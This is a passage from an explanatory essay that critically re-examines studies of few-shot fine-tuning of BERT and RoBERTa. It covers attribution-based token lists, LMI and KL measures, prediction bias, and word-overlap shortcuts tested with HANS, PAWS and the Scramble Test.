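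Francazi and colleagues show how randomness of this kind can produce an extreme imbalance. Each output's average across all inputs depends on the random weights, and its value also varies from one input to the next. The model predicts whichever label has the higher output, so the balance between labels depends on how large the gap between the two averages is relative to the variation between inputs.

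Suppose the output for "positive" is on average 0.4 higher than the output for "negative", and the difference follows a normal distribution across reviews. The model then labels 58% of reviews positive if the standard deviation of the difference is 2, and 98% if it is 0.2. An untrained head can therefore give nearly every review the same label if the model's summary vectors for different reviews are similar.

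In one demonstration, Francazi and colleagues passed photographs of cats and dogs through small, untrained image networks. Networks with one common choice of components usually classified almost all or almost none of the photographs as dogs, while those with another choice usually split them about evenly. They also report that the bias occurs when only the head is random and the rest of the network is pretrained, as in a BERT classifier before fine-tuning. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) later linked the effect to the position of the normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through a network.

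The five runs do not show that pretrained models have a stable preference for "positive". RoBERTa's accuracy equals the positive share to two decimals, so every run must have labelled essentially all the reviews positive. If each run had started with a fresh random head, equally likely to favour either label, all five would have had only a 1 in 16 chance of agreeing. It seems more likely that the runs shared the same initial head, or that Chen and colleagues evaluated the untrained model just once. Testing a few dozen random heads on the same pretrained model would show whether the preference persists across heads.

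Even with very little data, fine-tuning changes the pretrained layers as well as correcting the random head. Ingle and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, with eight examples per label. The vectors in the early layers stayed close to those of the pretrained model, while those in the later layers changed a great deal. Training only the head gave worse results than also training at least some of the pretrained layers. The accuracy gained from a handful of examples therefore depends on changes inside the pretrained model, and attribution might reveal what those changes respond to.

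### Local mutual information

An attribution method explains one prediction at a time, so Chen and colleagues needed a way to summarise many explanations. They picked 1,000 test reviews at random and scored the tokens of each with sampling Shapley, which averages a token's effect over random orders of adding tokens to the input. They kept the ten highest-scoring tokens from each review and pooled them. They then measured how strongly each token was tied to each predicted label, using local mutual information (LMI):

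$$\text{LMI}(e, y) = p(e, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid e)}{p(y)}$$

Here *p*(*e*, *y*) is the share of the pool made up of token *e* in reviews that the model labelled *y*, *p*(*y* | *e*) is the share of *e*'s occurrences that come from those reviews, and *p*(*y*) is the share of the whole pool that comes from them. The model's labels may be wrong.

The logarithm measures how skewed the token is towards the label. On its own, it would give the top score to every word that occurred only once. The factor *p*(*e*, *y*) prevents this by giving more weight to frequent tokens, but it can easily give them too much.

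In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 tokens, half come from reviews that the model classified as positive. The word "superb" occurs eight times, always in those reviews, so its LMI for the positive label is 0.0008 × ln 2, or 0.00055. The word "the" occurs 600 times, 360 of them in those reviews, so its LMI is 0.036 × ln 1.2, or 0.0066. The LMI of "the" is twelve times as high, although "superb" predicts the label perfectly and "the" predicts it only 60% of the time.

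A word can have a high LMI even when its skew toward one label is meaningless. If "the" occurred 312 times under the positive label and 288 times under the negative one, the counts would be within one standard error of an even split, but its LMI would still be 0.0012, more than double that of "superb". A stop word can therefore top the list without having much effect on any prediction.

As written, the formula also fails when a model predicts only one label, because *p*(*y* | *e*) and *p*(*y*) are then both 1 for every token, which makes the logarithm and every LMI score 0. The untrained RoBERTa predicts only one label, yet Chen and colleagues used its positive-label LMI scores as a reference and reported how far the nine-review model had moved from them.

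In their lists of top tokens for the untrained BERT on Yelp, the full stop comes first in both the positive and the negative list. This is another anomaly, because when there are two labels, a token over-represented under one must be under-represented under the other, so its LMI can be positive for only one of them.

The published numbers must therefore come from a calculation that differs from the printed formula. *p*(*y*) may be the number of *reviews* with label *y* divided by the number of *tokens* in the pool, which would make it ten times too small. Every token that occurs under a label would then tend to get a positive score for it, and frequency would matter even more. In the example above, "the" with an even split would score 29 times as high as "superb". This conjecture would account for both anomalies.

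### The top tokens with 0, 9 and 99 reviews

Chen and colleagues list these, in order, as the ten strongest tokens for BERT on IMDB. CLS and SEP are the special tokens at the start and end of the input, and "##" marks a fragment that continues a word.

| Training reviews | Predicted negative | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | we, ##zog, quotation mark, ##men, opening bracket, apostrophe, SEP, capitalism, lynch, hell | full stop, CLS, SEP, s, comma, t, movie, film, plot, closing bracket |
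| 99 | bad, not, no, worst, t, off, terrible, nothing, stupid, boring | SEP, and, great, full stop, good, CLS, love, comma, film, characters |

Chen and colleagues report that when BERT is fine-tuned on nine reviews, the leading tokens for the negative label are frequent ones unrelated to the task. They conclude that the rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% "is not reasonable", and that BERT starts to use informative words such as "bad" and "good" only with more examples, as in the 99-review model.

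The lists for the untrained model are very weak evidence about pretraining. BERT classified about 1.3% of the reviews as negative, which would be about 13 of the 1,000 that Chen and colleagues explained. The negative list would then be based on some 130 tokens, and a word such as "capitalism" could get onto it from a single review. ("Lynch" may simply be the director David Lynch.) Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen these rare tokens during pretraining, but the small sample is enough to explain why they appear. Nearly every review was classified as positive, so a token can hardly be skewed towards that class, and the ranking in the positive list mostly reflects how often a token made the top ten.

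The same small sample weakens another of their findings, that fine-tuning first changes the model's behaviour on the label it rarely predicted. They measured this change by comparing each model's LMI scores with those of the untrained model using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as the distributions differ more. For BERT after nine reviews, the divergence was 2.26 for the negative label and 0.45 for the positive one. After 199 reviews, the positive label had the larger divergence, at 1.60 compared with 1.21 for the negative label.

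A change in how the model handles negative reviews would produce this pattern, but so would a poor reference, because any new list based on hundreds of reviews will look very different from one based on 13. The initial bias also matters, because a model that starts by calling everything positive can improve only by calling some reviews negative. Its early changes will therefore show up on the negative side, whatever features it uses.

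Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with the tokens in the training reviews. BERT's divergence from these tokens was mostly smaller on Yelp than on IMDB. For the negative label after nine reviews, for example, it was 0.66 on Yelp and 0.90 on IMDB. They take this to suggest that the model may apply shallow patterns from film reviews to business reviews. But the measure compares lists of tokens, and common tokens can make two lists similar even if the model has not transferred a learned pattern. Ten tokens are also a larger share of a short Yelp review than of a long film review, which could affect how many common tokens get into the pool.

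### Can stop words explain the gain from nine reviews?

The nine-review model classifies 60% of 24,986 unseen reviews correctly. A rule learned from a chance correlation could limit accuracy on new reviews, but on average it could not raise accuracy ten points above chance. The model must therefore have learned something that correlates with sentiment across IMDB, and also on Yelp, where accuracy was 61.61%. Some stop words may correlate with sentiment in this way. For instance, negative reviews might use more negations, or positive ones might use "and" more often. Chen and colleagues did not measure this, and a correlation that holds across films, restaurants and other businesses might not be spurious.

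Many of the tokens in question are in all nine training reviews, so their presence or absence cannot separate the labels. CLS and SEP are in every review, and in texts of this length the full stop and "the" are in nearly every one. A word that occurs in 99% of reviews has a 91% chance of occurring in all nine training examples. Its position or the number of times it occurs could still carry information about the labels. These tokens can also get high attribution scores for reasons unrelated to their meaning. The head predicts from the vector at the CLS position, and BERT's layers can gather information about the surrounding sentence at a full stop or SEP. Removing such a token may disrupt the calculation even if the evidence came from "dreadful" three words earlier.

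A model that has learned almost nothing would probably produce a similar list of stop words. If the nine-review model responds so weakly to individual words that the differences between their Shapley scores are mostly sampling error, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a review would be close to a random selection from its text, with many stop words and punctuation marks among them. No single sentiment word is nearly as frequent as "the" or the comma, and LMI gives extra weight to frequent tokens. Chen and colleagues could have tested whether noise explains the list by shuffling the scores within each review and recomputing it, but they report no such baseline.

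Averaging over reviews can also hide the words that raise a classifier's accuracy above chance. A classifier might recognise the sentiment in one review out of five, always from words such as "awful" or "superb", and guess on the rest. Its accuracy would be 20% + 80% / 2, or 60%, about the same as BERT's with nine reviews. All of its advantage over chance would come from sentiment words, but 800 of the 1,000 explanations would describe guesses, and their tokens would make up most of the pool. Whether BERT behaved like this is unknown, but the reported accuracy and the list of frequent tokens are compatible with it.

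The label "stop word" is a poor guide to what is irrelevant in a review. The English stop-word list in NLTK, a Python text-processing toolkit, includes "not", "no", "off" and "t", which are all among the ten strongest negative tokens at 99 reviews. A model that ignored these tokens would be a worse classifier. "Not" and "no" can reverse the sentiment of a phrase. The "t" comes mostly from words like "isn't" and "didn't", which BERT's tokeniser splits at the apostrophe, so it often marks a negation too.

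The positive list at 99 reviews is a further reason not to treat frequent tokens as a sign that a model's accuracy rests on the wrong features. Only "great", "good" and "love" express sentiment, and the list also contains both special tokens, the full stop, the comma and "and". Yet the model classifies 85% of film reviews and 88% of Yelp reviews correctly.

The classifier's top tokens on Yelp suggest that it learned something more general than the vocabulary of its training set. The negative list includes "rude" and the positive list "friendly", neither a typical judgement of a film. Ninety-nine film reviews are unlikely to contain enough examples of either word to teach a model that customers dislike rude staff. It is more likely that BERT already encoded whether such words were favourable, and that the film reviews taught the classifier to use that information.

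Chen and colleagues seem right that BERT, when trained on nine reviews, did not yet make much consistent use of words like "bad" and "great". These words are common enough in reviews to reach the top of the lists at 99 examples, but they are absent at nine. Showing that BERT relied on stop words instead would require changing the input. For example, one could remove the stop words from the test reviews, check whether accuracy fell from 60% towards 50%, and then do the same with sentiment words. Chen and colleagues report no such experiment on the nine-review model.

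### The check on faithfulness

All of this depends on the attributions being faithful. The deletion measure that Chen and colleagues used to compare four methods is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For each review, one deletes the highest-scoring word, then the two highest, and so on up to ten, and records each time how far the probability of the originally predicted label has fallen:

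$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{U+1}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\Big[p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus 1 \ldots u})\Big]$$

In this formula, *x* is the review, *y* is the predicted label, *U* is the largest number of deleted words (here 10), and *x*∖1…*u* is the review without its *u* highest-scoring words. The result is averaged over 1,000 test reviews, and higher is better.

| Method | BERT, IMDB | BERT, Yelp | RoBERTa, IMDB | RoBERTa, Yelp |
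|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling Shapley | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Attention weights | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Learned word masks | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The formula divides a sum of ten terms by eleven, so a score of 0.41 means that a deletion lowered the probability by 45 percentage points on average. For integrated gradients, the average drop was about 9 points. Deleting a few words out of a couple of hundred was often enough to undo BERT's prediction when sampling Shapley chose the words.

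The size of the gap depends partly on the test, because sampling Shapley and AOPC both measure how the model's output changes when tokens are missing. A word whose removal disrupts that output would score well on both, whether or not it served as evidence in the intact review.

More important for the stop-word claim, Chen and colleagues ran the check only on models trained with 1% of the data, or 199 reviews for IMDB. These models classify 85% to 90% of film reviews correctly, and their predictions are presumably confident enough for a deletion to make a large difference. A model with 60% accuracy may give most reviews a probability close to one half. Its tokens' scores would then differ only slightly, and the random error in sampling Shapley would be large by comparison. The high AOPC at 199 reviews therefore does not show that the token lists are reliable at nine.

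A separate AOPC score for the nine-review model would not be easy to interpret either. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) showed in *Normalized AOPC* that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model and the input. They illustrate this with two linear models, each a weighted sum of four inputs. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. The exact contribution of every input is known in both models, so the explanation is perfect.

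Deleting the first model's inputs one at a time, from largest to smallest, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the total drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. (Edin and colleagues delete every input and divide by the number of deletions, which differs slightly from the formula above.) The second model scores higher only because it concentrates its weight on fewer inputs.

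Redundant evidence has a similar effect. In another of their examples, the inputs come in two pairs, and either member of a pair is enough to preserve that pair's contribution to the output. The best order of deletion scores only 0.60, compared with 0.925 when both members are necessary. A long film review that calls the plot "dull", the acting "wooden" and the ending "awful" may resemble the redundant case, since deleting one of these words still leaves the model plenty of evidence.

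Edin and colleagues found that, for real models trained on the same dataset, the upper limit averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. RoBERTa's lower score on IMDB (0.25, against 0.41 for BERT) therefore does not show that its explanations were less faithful. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input. This does not change the order of the methods on any single review, so sampling Shapley would probably keep its large lead within each model.

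Later work also supports the choice of method. In *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*, Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of training data and found that sampling Shapley consistently gave more plausible and more faithful explanations than attention weights and integrated gradients. Their study is the closest follow-up to the nine-review experiment, which no one seems to have replicated directly.

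## Word overlap in inference and paraphrase tasks

Unlike a sentiment classifier, which reads one text, a classifier that reads a pair of sentences can also rely on how they relate. One of the easiest relations to learn is word overlap, the share of words that the sentences have in common. In 2022, Chen and colleagues concluded that few-shot models use overlap to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but their evidence comes from counting tokens in explanations, which cannot show that the models use it. Utama and colleagues had tested this more directly in 2021, with sentence pairs for which overlap gives the wrong answer. RoBERTa did fairly well on these pairs before fine-tuning and got most of them wrong afterwards.

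### How shared words mislead

In natural language inference, a classifier assigns one of three labels to a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) gives examples from MNLI, a large dataset that covers many genres of speech and writing. "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". Someone who says "i live in Carrollton" may or may not have a house there, so "I have a house in Carrollton" is neutral.

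Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), for example, a classifier decides whether two questions posted on Quora are duplicates.

Shared words are often a good clue in both tasks, but they can mislead. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but reverses who paid whom. "Who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama?" uses the same words as "Who pays for Obama's campaigning for Hillary?", but the two questions have different answers.

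McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked at pairs in MNLI's training set in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. They found 2,158 labeled entailment and only 261 with another label, so a classifier that always answers "entailment" is right on 89% of these pairs. The 261 exceptions may do little to keep a classifier from learning this rule. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could handle these with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

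McCoy and colleagues suspect that the imbalance comes from the way crowd workers write hypotheses, which would make it a collection bias. New datasets still have the problem. *SEA-NLI* (2026) describes an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and tests a rule that ignores meaning and labels the pairs with the most word overlap "entailment", those in the middle "contradiction" and the rest "neutral". The rule's F1 score (a measure similar to accuracy) was 57% on the unfiltered data and 40% on a harder, filtered set.

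To find out whether classifiers use such rules, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. It targets three rules, each a narrower version of the one before:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails for the doctor and the actor above.
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
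- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

HANS contains 5,000 pairs that follow each rule and 5,000 that break it. It has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a classifier that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

A BERT model trained on all of MNLI scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On HANS, it was right about almost every pair that followed the overlap rules but did far worse than chance on pairs that broke them. Its accuracy was 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, and crowd workers averaged 76%. The crowd workers were about as accurate on entailment (75%) as on non-entailment (77%), so their mistakes probably did not come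 from following those rules.

### Results with small training sets

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with a classification head on small samples of SNLI, an inference dataset based on image captions, and tested them on SNLI and MNLI. For paraphrases, they trained on small samples of QQP and tested on QQP and TwitterPPDB, which has sentence pairs from Twitter. They used the same percentages of training data as for film reviews, but these datasets are much larger, so 0.05% is 274 pairs in SNLI and 181 in QQP, compared with nine reviews in IMDB. Their largest samples, at 1%, have thousands of pairs and are hardly few-shot.

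The tables show accuracy averaged over five runs, with prediction bias in brackets.

| SNLI training pairs | BERT, SNLI | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, SNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.30% (0.65) | 32.95% (0.95) | 33.55% (1.00) | 33.24% (1.02) |
| 54 | 48.45% (0.20) | 34.77% (0.92) | 36.27% (0.61) | 32.48% (1.00) |
| 274 | 63.20% (0.08) | 37.58% (0.95) | 68.03% (0.13) | 42.41% (0.88) |
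| 549 | 69.13% (0.12) | 38.27% (0.93) | 77.04% (0.07) | 54.72% (0.75) |
| 2,746 | 77.63% (0.06) | 55.37% (0.45) | 83.84% (0.04) | 66.90% (0.37) |
| 5,493 | 80.33% (0.06) | 58.81% (0.34) | 85.43% (0.03) | 70.47% (0.20) |

| QQP training pairs | BERT, QQP | BERT, TwitterPPDB | RoBERTa, QQP | RoBERTa, TwitterPPDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.10% (0.46) | 44.44% (0.85) | 36.84% (1.26) | 18.93% (1.62) |
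| 36 | 65.33% (0.45) | 80.25% (0.35) | 66.26% (0.54) | 81.07% (0.38) |
| 181 | 69.82% (0.16) | 86.26% (0.14) | 71.64% (0.09) | 82.30% (0.21) |
| 363 | 73.65% (0.04) | 86.69% (0.07) | 76.82% (0.04) | 83.54% (0.21) |
| 1,815 | 79.06% (0.02) | 87.27% (0.03) | 81.91% (0.05) | 85.67% (0.06) |
| 3,631 | 80.16% (0.05) | 85.22% (0.07) | 83.19% (0.05) | 85.78% (0.08) |

Little of what BERT learned from captions transferred to other text. After training on 549 pairs, it classified 69% of SNLI examples correctly but only 38% of MNLI examples, where guessing gets about 33%. By contrast, the BERT model trained on 99 film reviews classified 88% of Yelp reviews correctly.

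Word overlap is not an obvious explanation for the poor transfer. It is correlated with entailment in MNLI too, so a classifier that relied on it should have done somewhat better than chance there. The prediction bias of 0.93 points to a simpler problem, that BERT left one of the three labels almost unused on MNLI. MNLI's sentences average 22 words and SNLI's 14, so a threshold learned from SNLI's captions, for overlap or another feature, may not have suited the longer text.

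### A 62-point gain from changing a constant answer

RoBERTa's accuracy on TwitterPPDB rose from 18.93% to 81.07% after fine-tuning on 36 pairs of Quora questions. This is the largest jump in either table, though it reflects almost no ability to tell paraphrases from other pairs.

The TwitterPPDB test set has 4,649 pairs, of which 880 are paraphrases and 3,769 are not. A classifier that always answers "paraphrase" scores 18.93%, and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores 81.07%. RoBERTa's two scores match these to two decimal places.

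The prediction bias confirms that the match is no accident. For a constant answer of "paraphrase", the bias is

$$\left|\frac{4{,}649 - 0}{4{,}649} - \frac{880 - 3{,}769}{4{,}649}\right| = 1.62,$$

and for a constant answer of "not a paraphrase" it is

$$\left|\frac{4{,}649 - 0}{4{,}649} - \frac{3{,}769 - 880}{4{,}649}\right| = 0.38.$$

Chen and colleagues report exactly these values. Allowing for rounding, the values imply that fine-tuned RoBERTa labelled at most about eight of the 4,649 pairs as paraphrases in an average run.

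Fine-tuning on the 36 examples therefore switched RoBERTa from always giving one answer to always giving the other. About 63% of QQP's training pairs are not duplicates, so in most samples of 36 the more common label would be "not a paraphrase". A model that learned only which label was more common would do very well on TwitterPPDB, where 81% of the pairs have that label.

The fall in prediction bias from 1.62 to 0.38 is just as misleading, because RoBERTa's answers were as one-sided after fine-tuning as before. The measure subtracts the label balance of the test data, so a model that always gives the same answer gets a lower bias score when that answer is the more common label.

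Other scores in the table are also less impressive when compared with a constant answer. After training on 36 examples, BERT scores 80.25% on TwitterPPDB, slightly worse than always answering "not a paraphrase". The best TwitterPPDB score at any training set size, 87.27%, is only about six points better than that constant answer. On QQP, the same constant answer gets 63.16%, and after 36 examples BERT scores about two points higher and RoBERTa about three.

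### Comparing explanations with the training data

Chen and colleagues looked for signs that the models had copied patterns from their training data. As with the film reviews, they pooled the highest-scoring tokens from 1,000 explained predictions, this time taking six from each. They scored these tokens for each label by local mutual information (LMI) and divided the scores by their sum to get a distribution over the vocabulary. They made a second distribution in the same way from all the tokens in the training examples.

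To compare the two, they used Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$KL(P \parallel Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Here *P*(*w*) is the weight of token *w* in the training data and *Q*(*w*) is its weight in the explanations. If *P* gives "man" and "dog" 0.5 each and *Q* gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), which is about 0.51.

The published method doesn't include a way to handle training tokens that never appear in the explanations. These tokens have *Q*(*w*) = 0, which makes the divergence infinite. There must be many of them, yet all the published values are finite. Chen and colleagues must have dropped these tokens or given them a small weight, and that choice could affect every value.

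For BERT on SNLI, the divergences were as follows.

| SNLI training pairs | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 274 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 549 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 2,746 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 5,493 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

With 549 or more training pairs, the explanations for entailment are closer to the training data than those for the other labels. Chen and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that models use word overlap to predict entailment. But the divergence used to measure closeness only compares how much weight each token has in two lists. With 2,746 training pairs, BERT's top ten tokens for entailment were SEP, the full stop, CLS, "and", "is", "a", "man", "there", "woman" and "people". Most of these are common in any set of image captions. Gardner and colleagues found that "there" was among the words tied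 to entailment in SNLI, so the list is at least as consistent with a single-word cue as with word overlap.

The divergences are also lower for SNLI and QQP than for the film reviews, and Chen and colleagues infer that models learn the patterns of sentence-pair datasets more easily. The experimental design alone would produce some of this difference. Six tokens are a large part of a pair of short captions, so the pool of top tokens is bound to resemble the captions as a whole, while ten tokens are a tiny part of a 268-word review. The sentence-pair models also had far more training examples at the same percentage of training data.

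### The claim that labels are learned at different times

Chen and colleagues also measured how far the explanations for each label had moved from those of the untrained model, as they had for the film reviews. They concluded that models adjust first to the labels they rarely predicted at the start.

Divergence was lower for the label BERT favoured before fine-tuning, most clearly in the paraphrase results. There, BERT initially favoured "paraphrase". After 181 QQP examples, the divergence was 0.14 for "paraphrase" and 0.49 for "not a paraphrase", and on TwitterPPDB it was 0.02 and 0.87. For inference, the differences were small. BERT initially favoured "neutral", and on MNLI after 274 examples the divergence was 0.41 for neutral, 0.43 for entailment and 0.45 for contradiction.

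The objection that the untrained model's list rests on too few predictions is weaker for QQP than for the film reviews. If the five runs leaned the same way, the untrained BERT's bias of 0.46 means it labeled about 40% of the pairs "not a paraphrase", which is enough for a reasonable list.

The other objection from the film reviews still applies, since a shift in the predictions could explain the result without any difference in learning. After 36 examples, BERT labelled about 86% of QQP pairs "not a paraphrase". At least half of these pairs must have had the other label before, and they brought new tokens into the "not a paraphrase" list. The remaining "paraphrase" predictions could all come from pairs that already had that label, so the "paraphrase" list was less likely to change.

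In the same table, the divergence of 0.00 for "paraphrase" for RoBERTa on TwitterPPDB after 36 examples is probably meaningless. It would mean that the model's explanations had not changed at all, but RoBERTa was by then giving this label to almost no pairs, so there can have been hardly any explanations to compare. Measuring a model's accuracy on each label as the training set grows would be a simpler way to find out when it learns each one.

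### Why token counts cannot show overlap

A list of tokens has no record of which words appeared together. Four made-up pairs show what gets lost.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A dog sleeps. | A dog sleeps. | entailment |
| A man runs. | A man runs. | entailment |
| A dog sleeps. | A man runs. | neutral |
| A man runs. | A dog sleeps. | neutral |

The words "dog", "sleeps", "man" and "runs" each occur twice per label. For every token, the probability of entailment given the token is 1/2, the same as the overall probability of entailment. The logarithm in the LMI formula is then 0, so every token scores 0 even though overlap predicts the label perfectly.

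When a token does appear on the list, the list doesn't show how the classifier used it. If "man" has a high score for entailment, the classifier may have checked whether "man" occurs in both sentences, or it may have learned a single-word cue, that captions with "man" tend to be labeled entailment.

A more faithful attribution method would not solve this, because pooling single-token attributions into one list loses the relation between the sentences, even if each attribution is perfect. Sampling Shapley again did best on the deletion measure, scoring 0.82 for BERT on SNLI, while the other three methods scored at most 0.35. High scores are not surprising here, because deleting ten words removes much of a short sentence pair.

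Researchers could keep more of the information by recording whether each high-scoring token also occurs in the other sentence, then comparing the scores of shared and unshared words. Chen and colleagues did not do this. Testing with a challenge set requires no explanations, because word overlap does not predict the correct label in such a set and researchers only have to count the classifier's answers.

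### The direct test

Utama and colleagues applied prompt-based fine-tuning to RoBERTa-large. An inference pair becomes a prompt such as "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned." The model compares the probabilities of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No", which stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The researchers first tested the model without fine-tuning.

They then fine-tuned it on 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 examples per label, with five random draws of the training data at each size. The largest sets have 1,536 pairs for inference and 1,024 for paraphrases, which is more than most people would call few-shot. Each training dataset had its own challenge set:

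- HANS tested the models trained on MNLI.
- PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) tested those trained on QQP. The pair about Hillary and Obama comes from it.
- The Scramble Test tested those trained on SNLI. It has comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man", followed by the same sentence or by one with the man and woman swapped.

The table gives median scores, measured as accuracy for MNLI, HANS, SNLI and Scramble and as F1 for QQP and PAWS. Guessing does not generally give an F1 of 50%.

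| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt-based, 512 per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Classification head, 512 per label | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Fine-tuning raised MNLI accuracy by 33 points and lowered HANS accuracy by almost eight. The drops on PAWS and Scramble were larger, at 22 and 15 points. Prompting did not prevent reliance on overlap, though it may have reduced it a little, since a classification head gave slightly lower scores throughout.

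The overall HANS score obscures most of the change because the overlap rule gives the correct answer for half of the pairs. In the lexical-overlap part, median accuracy reached 100% on the pairs that follow the rule and fell below 10% on those that break it. RoBERTa had come to answer "entailment" for almost any pair with the same words.

Larger training sets also mean more training steps, so Utama and colleagues varied the number of passes through a fixed set. Accuracy on the pairs that break the rules dropped early and then levelled off, and for the same number of steps it fell less with 32 examples per label than with 512. The amount of data therefore seems to matter more than the amount of training. Three other prompt templates gave similar results, with HANS accuracy starting between 61% and 62% and ending between 52% and 56%. With the smaller RoBERTa and two sizes of BERT, HANS accuracy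 started between 55% and 59% and fell to about 50%.

McCoy and colleagues' counts help explain why more data made things worse. MNLI has about 131,000 training pairs per label. A random set with 512 pairs per label would contain, on average, eight entailment pairs with complete overlap and one pair with complete overlap but a different label. With 16 per label, most sets would contain neither kind. So the smallest sets give little direct evidence about whether complete overlap predicts entailment, while larger sets mostly give evidence that it does. Partial overlap is more common and probably contributes too.

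Utama and colleagues point out that the untrained model scored higher on HANS (62.6%) than on MNLI (51.1%), but the scores aren't directly comparable because HANS has two labels and MNLI has three. Guessing would get 50% on HANS and about 33% on MNLI, so the model was further above chance on MNLI.

The scoring may also have helped the untrained model on the pairs that break the rules. On HANS, Utama and colleagues added the probabilities of "neutral" and "contradiction" to get one for "non-entailment". A model that gives each of the three labels equal probability would therefore answer "non-entailment", with two-thirds of the probability. Some of the later drop could come from the model becoming more confident and losing this advantage. This cannot explain all of the drop, because favouring one label does not raise average accuracy on a balanced set, and the untrained model was almost 13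 points above chance. The fine-tuned model's near-total failure on rule-breaking pairs does not depend on the comparison with the untrained model.

### A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights

Utama and colleagues saw the problem as a kind of forgetting. The pretrained model could make some use of word order, and fine-tuning on a small dataset seemed to overwrite this. They therefore added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values:

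$$L = \alpha L_{FT} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

In this formula, *L*_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, θ*ᵢ* is the current value of a weight and θ*ᵢ** is its pretrained value. The constant λ, set to 5,000, controls the strength of the penalty. Squaring penalizes one large change more than many small ones that add up to the same amount, since doubling a change quadruples its penalty.

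The balance between the two terms, α, rises during training:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here *t* is the training step, *k* is 0.01 and *t*₀ is the point 60% of the way through. In a run of 1,000 steps, α starts at 0.002, reaches 0.5 at step 600 and ends at 0.98. At step 600, moving a million weights by 0.0001 each would add 12.5 to the loss, while guessing evenly among three labels would add only 0.55. The penalty is therefore very strong for most of the run, and the labels have most of their influence near the end.

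The method simplifies an older one, elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes more heavily for weights that matter more to the original task. Identifying those weights would require a sample of the pretraining data. The simpler version penalises changes to all weights equally.

| RoBERTa-large, 512 per label | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
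| With penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| First 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |

The penalty raised the challenge scores by five to eight points and lowered the ordinary test scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points. It recovered about two-thirds of what fine-tuning had lost on HANS, but only about a third on PAWS and Scramble. The benefit was greatest with moderate amounts of data, such as 32 examples per label. Freezing the first 18 layers, another way to preserve pretrained weights, helped slightly more on HANS but lowered the MNLI score by almost eight points and also reduced the Scramble score.

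This is a good tradeoff for someone who expects misleading overlap and cannot collect more data. But the penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones, and it can only preserve abilities the pretrained model already has. With the penalty, all three challenge scores stayed below those of the model without fine-tuning.

Adding counterexamples to the training data can help more. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to MNLI's training data, BERT did very well on HANS and kept its accuracy on MNLI. But such pairs are hard to generate automatically. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a language model rewrote MNLI pairs to break up spurious features, and at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailment pairs with complete word overlap.

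### Larger and newer models

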